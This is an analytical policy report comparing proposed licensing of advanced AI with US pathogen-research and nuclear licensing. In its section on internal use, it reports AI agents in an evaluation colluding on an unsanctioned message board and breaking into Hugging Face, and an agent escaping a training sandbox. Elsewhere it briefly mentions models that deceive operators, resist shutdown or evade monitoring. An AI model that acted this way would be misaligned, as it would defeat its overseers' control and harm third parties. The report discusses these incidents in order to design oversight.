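| Modification | Loss of safeguards, or new abilities that nobody tested | The original model's record, and tests of the changed version |

### Computing capacity and training runs

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes requiring a compute licence for cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. This would make it harder to train a model in secret, but the agency would learn little from it about what any particular model will be able to do.

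The threshold is low, since about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, can reach it. ControlAI would also require a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train. A facility exactly at the compute threshold, running at full speed without a break, would need

10^25 / 10^17 = 10^8 seconds

to perform that many operations, which is just over three years. The compute licence would therefore cover many university and company clusters that could not realistically train such a model alone. A low threshold does make it harder to split a large run among several small facilities, but registration would reveal that too, and the agency could keep licences for the largest sites.

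US senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed lighter duties at these stages in their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware would report big purchases and vet their customers, especially foreign ones. Developers would notify an oversight body before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, if the model was general-purpose or meant for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. The framework also calls for regular reviews of this threshold, which would soon miss capable models if it stayed fixed.

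To get ControlAI's training licence, a developer would submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including how it would shut down a system that proved too dangerous. An agency can judge security and shutdown procedures before training starts, because they should already exist by then. A training licence therefore works best as a check on whether the developer can contain whatever it produces.

### Use inside the company

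In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but in August the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that the agents had built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators neither expected nor authorised.

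A law that required a licence only for release would not have applied, because OpenAI was still testing. The incident also shows that waiting for good evidence is risky, because the tests that would support a release licence can themselves cause harm. An agency that licensed training and testing could have required stronger isolation, though it might still have missed the weakness, as OpenAI did.

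OpenAI later added controls of its own. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain it. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases.

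This is close to a staged licence, except that the company judges its own evidence and can change the procedure when a competitor gets ahead. It suggests that reviewing a model before staff use it is feasible, but a few months of one company's practice is too little evidence to show whether such reviews catch dangerous models.

An agency would have far more evidence when licensing internal use than when licensing training, if it could see that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why obtaining and interpreting it could be difficult. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.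 Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations, so even an agency with full access might have struggled to reach a firm conclusion.

Anthropic plans to go further. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates its computing power. Outside evaluators based at the company would get access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These commitments are voluntary. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for mandatory, independent audits and for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

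The main practical objection to licensing internal use is that developers produce many intermediate versions of a model, and a 60-day review of each would stop ordinary research. An agency could instead license a series of models up to a stated level of capability, under stated security conditions, and require a new decision when a version exceeds that level. The developer would then have to keep testing during training, as the 2024 draft of the Responsible AI Act would have required.

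### Release and modification

The senators' framework would require a licence only for release. Developers would first undergo an evaluation, and the result would determine how widely they could share the model. A low-risk model could be released as open source, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers or restricted public use. This is a sensible way to deal with copying, because open-source release is the one form nobody can undo, and the agency would allow it only for models with the least potential for harm.

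The evaluation would consider only safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. That gives officials less room to make arbitrary demands than the Responsible AI Act would have, but a model that tended to deceive its operators or resist shutdown could pass if the evaluators saw no connection to one of the four threats.

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers of the most advanced AI systems from deploying them without taking part. Developers would not have to pass the evaluation, so the government would learn about a dangerous model before release but would need a further power to keep it off the market.

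In China, scholars led by a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law in 2023 that would require a permit to develop or supply any AI product on a "negative list". For other products, a filing with the authorities would be enough. Companies would know whether they needed a permit, and the government could update the list without new legislation. However, a list of products suits specialised systems better than general-purpose models, because the same general-purpose model can write advertisements and plan a cyberattack.

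A release licence covers the model that the agency examined, not modified versions of it. ControlAI would require developers who build on a licensed model to get an application licence, with automatic approval if they add no significant capability. A developer who retrains a model to stop refusing harmful requests could therefore get automatic approval, because the retraining may add no capability even though it makes the model much more dangerous to release. Automatic approval should also require that the safeguards still work.

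| Draft | Before or during training | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's licensing plan | Licences for large computing capacity and large training runs | No separate licence | Licence for applications, automatic if they add no significant capability |
| *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* | Hardware reports, notification of training, security standards | Licence, in tiers | No separate licence |
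| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No licence | Compulsory federal evaluation | No licence |
| Chinese scholars' model law | Permit to develop listed products | Permit to supply listed products | Depends on the list |

None of these drafts includes a separate licence for using a model inside the company. OpenAI has since added its own review at that stage. The 2024 draft of the Responsible AI Act came closer, since it included a licence for holding a model's weights.

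### The UK bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, introduced a bill drawn up by ControlAI that would prohibit the most dangerous AI instead of licensing it. The group's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that could seriously damage UK security because it can neutralise, circumvent or displace the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

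| Offence in ControlAI's draft | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence or facilitating its development, intentionally or recklessly | Life imprisonment; for a company, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Intentionally deploying or operating it | The same |
| Intentionally pursuing automated AI research | The same |
| Failing to take prescribed precautions | A fine, which the home secretary sets by regulation |
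| Hiding information from the government | Two years in prison, a fine or both |
| Obstructing inspectors, or defying a suspension notice or emergency direction | Two years in prison, a fine or both |

A company with worldwide sales of £10 billion could therefore face a fine of £1 billion for developing superintelligence, plus about £1.4 million for each day it continued. The court would also have to confiscate the model, its training data and the hardware, and normally order their destruction.

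The ban would also cover systems far less capable than superintelligence. The draft names four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Each counts only if the system can do it without meaningful human control. Deliberately making a system materially better at one of these skills would count as facilitating superintelligence, even if the developer meant the work to be beneficial. A security company that trained an AI to find weaknesses in its customers' networks could be committing a crime punishable by life imprisonment if the system could also break into networks without permission.

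The draft's rules on automated AI research are an even more immediate problem for developers. They cover AI that carries out a substantial part of the research and influences its aims or methods without a person approving each material stage. Anthropic says companies increasingly use AI systems to build the next versions of those systems, so the offence could cover work that is becoming routine. The draft applies only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom, but that could include work by Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

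Sobel argues for a ban because "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. If he is right, no applicant could present an honest safety case. If licences were available anyway, companies could lobby for one and officials could make a fatal mistake by granting it. Under a ban, investors would also know that spending more on an application will not help.

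The argument for licensing is that an agency can respond to new evidence. It can approve a project once someone works out how to control it, while under the British draft a developer would have to persuade Parliament to amend the law. With licensing, a developer near the boundary can also find out whether its project is allowed before starting it. Under the draft's ban, the developer has to judge for itself whether its next model comes too close, and a jury may decide years later that it was reckless.

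ControlAI's draft partly addresses this problem by letting the home secretary intervene early. A suspension notice could stop work that was likely to break the law. If a precursor skill approached a level that threatened national security, an emergency direction could halt the work for up to six months, even if the developer had done nothing wrong. The home secretary could renew the direction after giving Parliament reasons. Officials would therefore still have to assess individual projects, as a licensing agency does, but they could only stop projects, not approve them.

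A legislature can license some AI projects and ban others. ControlAI's licensing plan would license large training runs but ban superintelligence, systems that improve other AI systems, and systems without a safety case. Combining licences with a ban makes sense if the ban covers only projects that no applicant could justify on present evidence, and if drafters can define those projects narrowly. The precursor offences in the British draft are too broad because they would punish deliberate improvements in hacking ability that an agency might reasonably license under strict conditions.

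### Altman and Brockman's limits, and Kaplan's reply

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, an approach between a ban and a licence. Developers could pass each limit only after showing they had sufficient safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

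The proposal lacks most of what a licensing law would need. According to Constantin, it does not settle where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), dismissed it as a fancy way of setting no limits. That is harsh, since the two men who proposed it accept that a company should have to justify further progress. But without an outside judge, each company would decide whether its own safeguards were sufficient.

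They did suggest a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed earlier in November that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a model assigns probability *p*_i to the word that actually comes next at position *i*. Over *N* words, its average loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln *p*_i

and its perplexity is e^L. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.) A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

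Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. The first is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks such as solving science problems and writing code, and loss does not measure those gains.

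*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures from Anthropic's scoring of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. GPT-4o and o3 also had about equal losses, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between them to reinforcement learning.

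Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make the loss look worse by changing how it trains the model, without making the model less capable. The third is that companies whose pretraining was restricted would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

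Independent forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reached a similar view in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They think a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing development. They note that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so appear less advanced than it was. But they also consider a perplexity limit harder to manipulate than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it at least involves a definite number. Their concern about safety cases also applies to licensing laws that rely heavily on them.

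Besides loss, Kaplan would track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Since loss is available early, an agency could use it to help decide whether a training run should continue. The other measures need a trained model, so they are more useful for deciding on internal use and release. Developers would still need to show that their safeguards work, since a capability score only indicates how good the safeguards must be.

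### Where legislation stands

As of early December 2026, none of these drafts had become law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a US House draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that one safety group thought did too little about advanced AI. In July, Representative Ted Lieu proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown power could help once an incident has begun, provided the model still runs on computers the company controls, but it would not require anyone to review the model beforehand.

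Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger bill by September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, cited two Senate aides as saying that federal courts would also have a role. Under a power to block, unlike a licence, a model may go ahead unless the government acts. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

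Sobel's bill has little chance of passing in Britain. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter supporting it. But Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the government considered the bill the wrong approach, and bills from individual members rarely pass without government support. Out-Law expected Senator Bernie Sanders to introduce a similar ban in the US Senate, with poor prospects under a Republican majority.

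The British government prefers to have existing regulators control most AI "at the point of use", according to its written answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This works for a medical chatbot, which a health regulator can judge in its setting, but it does little about training or use inside an AI company. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's framework, including weak controls on training and internal use, no compulsory safety evidence before release, and no powers to halt deployment. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it is not a regulator, and developers can refuse it access.

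## What the licensing of pathogen research has shown

The US Federal Select Agent Program requires anyone to register before possessing, using or transferring certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, with an exemption for some diagnostic work. Congress ordered the programme in 2002, the year after anthrax spores sent through the post killed five people. Registration is in effect a licence. A laboratory that keeps anthrax must let inspectors in, whereas AI developers can turn Britain's testers away. The requirement applies as soon as a laboratory acquires a vial, even if nobody intends to make a product, so the programme is the closest existing case of licensing research itself.

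### How the Select Agent Program works

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regulates the listed agents that threaten people, and a branch of the Department of Agriculture regulates those that threaten animals or crops. Both agencies regulate agents that threaten people and animals alike, such as the anthrax bacterium. The list includes the Ebola virus, the plague bacterium, ricin and the foot-and-mouth virus. The agents most open to deliberate misuse are in a class called Tier 1, which has stricter rules, and about half of all registered institutions hold at least one Tier 1 agent.

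An applicant lists the agents it wants, the rooms where it will keep them, the people who will have access and the work they will do. It also needs plans for security, safety and emergencies. Inspectors visit before the agency issues a certificate, which the institution normally has to renew every three years. The institution must also get approval before changing these details. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, the two agencies approved 960 such changes that year, or about four per institution, and more than half revised the description of a laboratory's work. The certificate therefore licenses a site but also gives the agency some control over individual projects.

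The FBI checks the records of everyone who applies for access. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people, including seven who were in the country unlawfully and six with serious criminal convictions. Four of the 18 appealed, and none succeeded. A records check cannot show what a person intends to do. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters were sent by a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory who had authorised access to the bacterium.

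Inspectors may arrive unannounced, and they grade each breach as low, moderate or serious, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. An institution with deep-rooted problems can agree to a supervised plan to correct them. Otherwise it has 30 days to correct them before it risks losing its registration. If a breach endangers health, the agency can suspend the whole registration or only the part that covers the faulty laboratory. It can also revoke the registration of an institution that repeatedly fails to comply, refer cases to investigators who can seek fines, and report possible crimes to the FBI.

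Three kinds of experiment need separate approval, even in a registered laboratory:

- giving a listed agent resistance to a drug, if it does not acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control
- making DNA that carries the genes for an extremely lethal toxin, a description that only botulinum toxin currently fits
- combining the virus that causes COVID-19 with virulence genes from the 2003 SARS virus, or the reverse

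Researchers also need approval to possess the product of such an experiment. The programme received two requests in 2024, both for botulinum toxin, and approved both. But it does sometimes refuse requests. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), an evaluation for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that the programme had prevented about ten potentially hazardous experiments by late 2021.

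### What the accident figures can show

The programme publishes more about accidents than most regulators of research do. It defines a release as any incident that exposes a worker or gets past primary containment, so its count of releases includes needlestick injuries and bites from infected animals.

| 2024 | Registered institutions | Unregistered laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 230 | Unknown |
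| Reported releases | 83 | 190 |
| People who received health checks or treatment afterwards | 69 | 876 |
| Resulting illnesses | 0 | 0 |

Institutions also reported nine losses and no thefts. One institution later found its missing material, and the other eight losses resulted from poor record-keeping, such as failing to note that someone had used or destroyed a sample.

Recorded releases rose from 158 in 2020, one of which made a worker ill (Federal Select Agent Program, 2022), to 273 in 2024. The total depends heavily on hospital and diagnostic laboratories, which may discover a listed agent in a patient's sample after staff have handled it on an open bench. A rise could mean more accidents, more infected patients or more conscientious reporting.

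Unregistered laboratories accounted for 93% of the people in the table who needed health services, but this does not show that licensing makes laboratories safer, because staff at a registered laboratory know what they are handling and can prepare for it. A better test would compare similar research laboratories with and without licences, but the law requires all of them to have one. There is also no good baseline from before the programme. Anderson-Samways and Acharya note that the United States then had no nationwide rules for institutions using these agents.

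Work in registered laboratories has caused no known deaths among staff and no known illness among the public since 2003. That record rules out frequent disasters, but it says much less about rare ones. If outbreaks happened at random at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in 22 years would be

e^(−22*r*)

The chance of a clean record is about 6% if outbreaks happen once every eight years on average, and 80% if they happen once every hundred years. A clean record is therefore likely even under a system that lets a pathogen escape once a century, and a single pandemic could outweigh all the harm from lesser accidents.

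Enforcement figures are also hard to interpret. By 2016, when it oversaw about 300 institutions, the programme had suspended or revoked about ten registrations. Anderson-Samways and Acharya take this as a sign that the programme has reduced risky behaviour. Three former CDC officials told them that the licensing process was very effective, though former inspectors have reason to view inspection favourably. The suspensions show that inspectors found serious breaches and acted on them, but not how many accidents would otherwise have followed. In 2024 the programme carried out 196 inspections without suspending or revoking any registration, which is equally consistent with good compliance and lenient enforcement.

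Some published figures measure only how fast the office works. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual summaries, its inspectors issued 197 final reports in 2024, taking 16 working days on average, and 164 in 2025, taking 19. A prompt report helps a laboratory correct a fault, but the number of reports does not measure how serious the faults were.

The numbers also leave out laboratories that should have registered but did not. Since 2003, federal authorities have learned of at least 100 cases of listed agents in unregistered facilities, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting*, an account of a government notice. That is about five known cases a year.

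### What it costs researchers

A 2010 executive order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, recorded concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate research. It attributed the problem to variation between government departments and poor coordination of their inspections, and it created Tier 1 so that the strictest security requirements could apply to fewer agents.

Beatrice Dias and colleagues looked for such an effect in a study published the same year. They counted scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2002 law, using research on the unlisted bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* as a comparison. Anthrax and Ebola research both gained papers and authors after 2002, but the cost per paper in US funding rose roughly two- to fivefold, and authors came and went faster than in the comparison field. The rules probably explain part of the increase in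 cost. But the government was also spending heavily on biodefence, and laboratories might have published fewer papers per dollar while funding grew so quickly, even without new rules.

There is little later evidence. Anderson-Samways and Acharya describe the evidence that the programme has hindered biodefence research as "limited and mixed". The number of registered institutions fell from about 300 in 2016 to 230 in 2024. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, but an institution that had switched to other research because of the paperwork might say the same.

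New applicants can face long delays. Two of the 15 applications open during 2024 had arrived in 2019. The programme approved one of them in 2024, at least four years after receiving it, and the other applicant withdrew. The annual report doesn't explain the delay, and the approved applicant may have been building its laboratory for much of that time. A legislature that copies this model should require the agency to publish how long applicants wait and whether the agency or the applicant is causing the delay.

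### Pathogens that are not on the list

Work on a listed agent requires registration regardless of who funds it, and companies make up 17% of registered institutions. But the programme covers only the agents that officials have thought to list. They can list an engineered virus in advance, as they did with hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses, but the 2024 list does not cover a COVID-19 virus made more transmissible without adding SARS genes. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider this reliance on a list the programme's main weakness, since the worst biological catastrophes could come from pathogens that do not exist yet.

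Canada licenses the work as well as the organism. Its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act sorts pathogens into risk groups by how seriously they threaten individuals and the public. The schedules name many of them, but the Act also covers any unlisted organism that fits the definition of a risk group. An applicant must assess what could go wrong with its research and plan how to control those risks, including when it shares the results. The most dangerous known agents stay on a list with stricter rules, so it is clear which agents those rules cover.

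This design is better in principle. Anderson-Samways and Acharya call it particularly good, though probably far from perfect, but they judge it by what the law covers and do not compare accidents in the two countries. A risk-based licence also requires officials to judge the risk of a pathogen that nobody has made, and informed experts disagree about such cases. None of the proposals to make the American programme more risk-based took effect. Anderson-Samways and Acharya could not establish why, but suggest that the CDC may have lacked the expertise or feared liability for a mistaken assessment.

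### US gain-of-function policy since May 2025

The United States has tried to regulate research on unlisted pathogens through its research grants. The main dispute is over gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. They hope to prevent pandemics by predicting how viruses will evolve and designing vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

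Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 told agencies to suspend federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research and to write a new policy. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed in July 2026. It forbids federal funding for an experiment that meets two conditions. The experiment must aim at, achieve or run a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

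- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, transmissible or easy to disperse
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses.

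Research that only might produce one of these outcomes can still get federal money after a review. The lead scientist first states in writing whether the project falls into this class. If it does, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps write an assessment of risks and benefits and a plan for avoiding the forbidden outcomes. A single national review body then aims to advise the funding agency within 90 days. If the work may have unexpectedly become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

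The review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work does not need review. These random checks make self-classification safer, but at least three out of four false statements would still go unaudited. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for creating the review body and 17 November for agencies' guidance to institutions. The 2025 suspension continues until both exist. It covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu.

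Those projects illustrate the main complaint, which is that the policy's categories are too broad. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, but researchers often grow drug-resistant strains to learn how a drug works, and resistance is one of the seven outcomes. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will complicate matters. One of them, according to Huxiu, is the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter control of such research and thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology said the broad categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign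 collaboration*. It would prefer to spend money on safer facilities and training.

An outcome alone does not trigger the ban. The experiment must also threaten serious harm to society. The policy explicitly permits work on essential medical products and excludes outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely. But the line between the banned class and the reviewable one depends on whether a risk is "substantial" or merely "non-trivial", and the policy attaches no number to either word. A scientist who misjudges which class an experiment belongs to could lose five years of funding, so the safest choice may be to study something else.

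### The Risky Research Review Act and a single agency

The July 2026 policy controls funding but does not make the experiments illegal. A university that receives federal life-science funding must monitor its privately funded work and report any dangerous projects once a year. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the same procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* found that federal policy and guidance generally do not cover privately funded research, and that outside the Select Agent Program, no overarching law enforces laboratory safety with penalties. A private laboratory can therefore lawfully make an unlisted virus more transmissible, even if every federal agency would refuse to fund the work. According to the policy, closing this gap would take further legislation.

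Senator Rand Paul proposed the Risky Research Review Act in 2024 as S. 4667, and reintroduced it with Senator Gary Peters in March 2025 as S. 854. The bill would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, an independent agency that could bar federal funding for high-risk research. The president would appoint its nine members: an executive director, five scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. No one who had worked for the federal government in the previous three years could serve. The Senate's homeland security committee sent the bill to the full Senate without amendment in September 2025, the last step listed in the bill's text (U.S. Senate, *Risky Research Review Act*, 2025).

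The bill would put the refusal in a statute, which a later president could not simply withdraw, but like the policy, it controls only federal money.

| | Select Agent Program | Canada | July 2026 US policy | Risky Research Review Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Listed agent | Listed agent, or one that fits a risk group | Expected outcome, with any harmful agent | Expected outcome, mostly with high-consequence pathogens |
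| Private work | Covered | Covered | Annual reports from federally funded institutions | Not covered |
| Who decides | CDC or Department of Agriculture | Public health agency | Funding agency, on advice | Independent board |
| Effect of a refusal | Work is illegal | Work is illegal | No federal money | No federal money |

Five scientists cannot be specialists in every field from influenza to crop disease. The bill makes it harder to cover these fields by treating a member's own high-risk research as a potential conflict of interest, and the executive director may not have done such research with federal funding in the previous three years. But a member with a conflict could step aside from a single decision, and the board could consult outsiders. There are also some grounds for optimism in the Select Agent Program. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that its inspectors mostly had adequate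 expertise, though they needed more continuous training. One former official said the inspectors often lacked the knowledge to keep up with the very latest research.

The bill can also fairly be criticized for its breadth. It defines gain-of-function research as any experiment that "may enhance" the transmissibility or virulence of a high-consequence pathogen, without saying how likely the enhancement must be, and the board could add pathogens by majority vote. But its definition of those pathogens starts with named groups, such as the coronaviruses related to SARS, and pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably and cause significant disease. It excludes ordinary seasonal influenza. The July 2026 policy has no such filter and applies to any agent that can harm a living thing or even spoil equipment, so the bill would be less likely to cover a routine tuberculosis project.

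Delay could be the most serious practical problem. One board would handle proposals from every federal agency, and its members could keep outside jobs. A legislature could reduce delays by funding full-time staff, setting a deadline and letting the board approve standard experiments as a group rather than one by one. A slow agency would still be better than one that decides quickly because it has too few reviewers to read the applications.

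Some biosafety specialists would go further and bring scattered oversight into a single National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency, independent of research funders. If Congress also gave it authority over private laboratories, the agency could oversee work that grant conditions don't cover. It might also simplify compliance for researchers, because a university may currently have to satisfy the Select Agent Program, NIH's biosafety rules and the gain-of-function policy for the same project. However, the agency would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts, and any backlog would delay the whole field. It would make sense for the agency to start with the most dangerous work and leave routine projects to institutions' own committees, as the European and Australian laws on genetically modified organisms largely do.

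### When the funder is also the regulator

NIH has both funded and overseen research since it issued its guidelines on recombinant DNA in 1976. It now plans to replace those guidelines, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending its rules to all biohazards while reducing administrative requirements for low-risk work. Each institution would have to commit in writing to comply, and NIH's approval of that commitment would last four years, according to its summary of the changes (NIH, 2026).

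A funder is well placed to supervise research because it sees proposals early, employs people who understand them and can stop paying without going to court. But officials who chose a project for its scientific promise must then decide whether it is too dangerous, and a refusal may suggest that they chose badly. After an accident, they would be investigating their own decision. This can distort the judgement of even honest officials, because they often trained in the same field as the applicants and share their view of what is worth knowing.

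The bias can also work against the researcher. A funding agency also answers to politicians, and it can refuse safe work to avoid a public row. An independent regulator would therefore protect applicants as well as the public, provided it has to give reasons that someone can review.

The July 2026 policy only partly separates the two roles. The funding agencies set up the review body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, and keep the final decision. The Risky Research Review Act would give that decision to a nine-member board outside the funding agencies. At most four members could have worked for, or as subcontractors to, any of five government bodies, including the NIH institute that funds infectious-disease research. A university scientist who depends on grants from another part of NIH might still qualify for the board, depending on conflict rules that the board would write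 with the government's ethics office.

The Select Agent Program avoids most of this because it issues licences, not grants. It has a related problem, since 13% of registered institutions belong to the federal government, and CDC and the Department of Agriculture run their own laboratories. Having one department inspect the other's laboratories would help, but both answer to the same president. An outside auditor who reported to Congress would be more independent.

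## Nuclear licensing

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both encouraged companies to build nuclear reactors and decided whether each one was safe enough to license. Critics said that promoting nuclear power was weakening the AEC's regulation of it. Their case grew stronger in 1972, when the AEC held hearings on emergency cooling systems for reactors and some of its own experts doubted the evidence that those systems would work. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and weapons to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

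Separating regulation from promotion did not immediately change how regulators worked, because the NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff and rules. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. A legislature that creates an independent regulator for another technology therefore has to consider who will staff it as well as whom they will report to.

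### From construction permit to decommissioning

A company that wants to build a power reactor in the United States can choose from several licensing routes. The oldest has two steps. The company first applies for a construction permit and submits a preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the site, the design and how the plant would cope with accidents. NRC engineers review the report, with advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts. The law requires a hearing before the NRC grants the permit, even if nobody objects. Neighbours, states and campaign groups can also ask for a contested hearing if they show that the plant could affect them and identify a specific fault in the application.

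Near the end of construction, the company submits a final safety analysis report and applies for an operating licence. The NRC can then judge the plant with much better information, but the company may already have spent billions of dollars without knowing whether it can run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial operation, largely because the state and county refused to take part in evacuation planning.

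In 1989 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added a combined licence, which grants permission to build and operate a plant before construction starts. A company can also get advance approval for a site or for a design that it plans to build repeatedly. Before loading fuel, the company still has to pass a list of inspections and tests showing that it built the plant as the licence describes. Only two reactors approved under this process have reached commercial operation, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*.

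A combined licence makes sense when engineers can finish the design on paper. The two-step licence is the better precedent for an AI model or an experiment on a virus that does not exist yet.

Once a power plant is running, NRC inspectors work there full time. These resident inspectors can go anywhere on the site without notice, and the NRC moves them after several years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Anthropic's plan to base outside evaluators at the company is similar but voluntary.

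According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the operator may change the plant without the regulator's approval if the change causes no "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. Other changes need a licence amendment. This test requires judgement, but it is clearer than the rule about added "features" in the 2024 draft of the Responsible AI Act.

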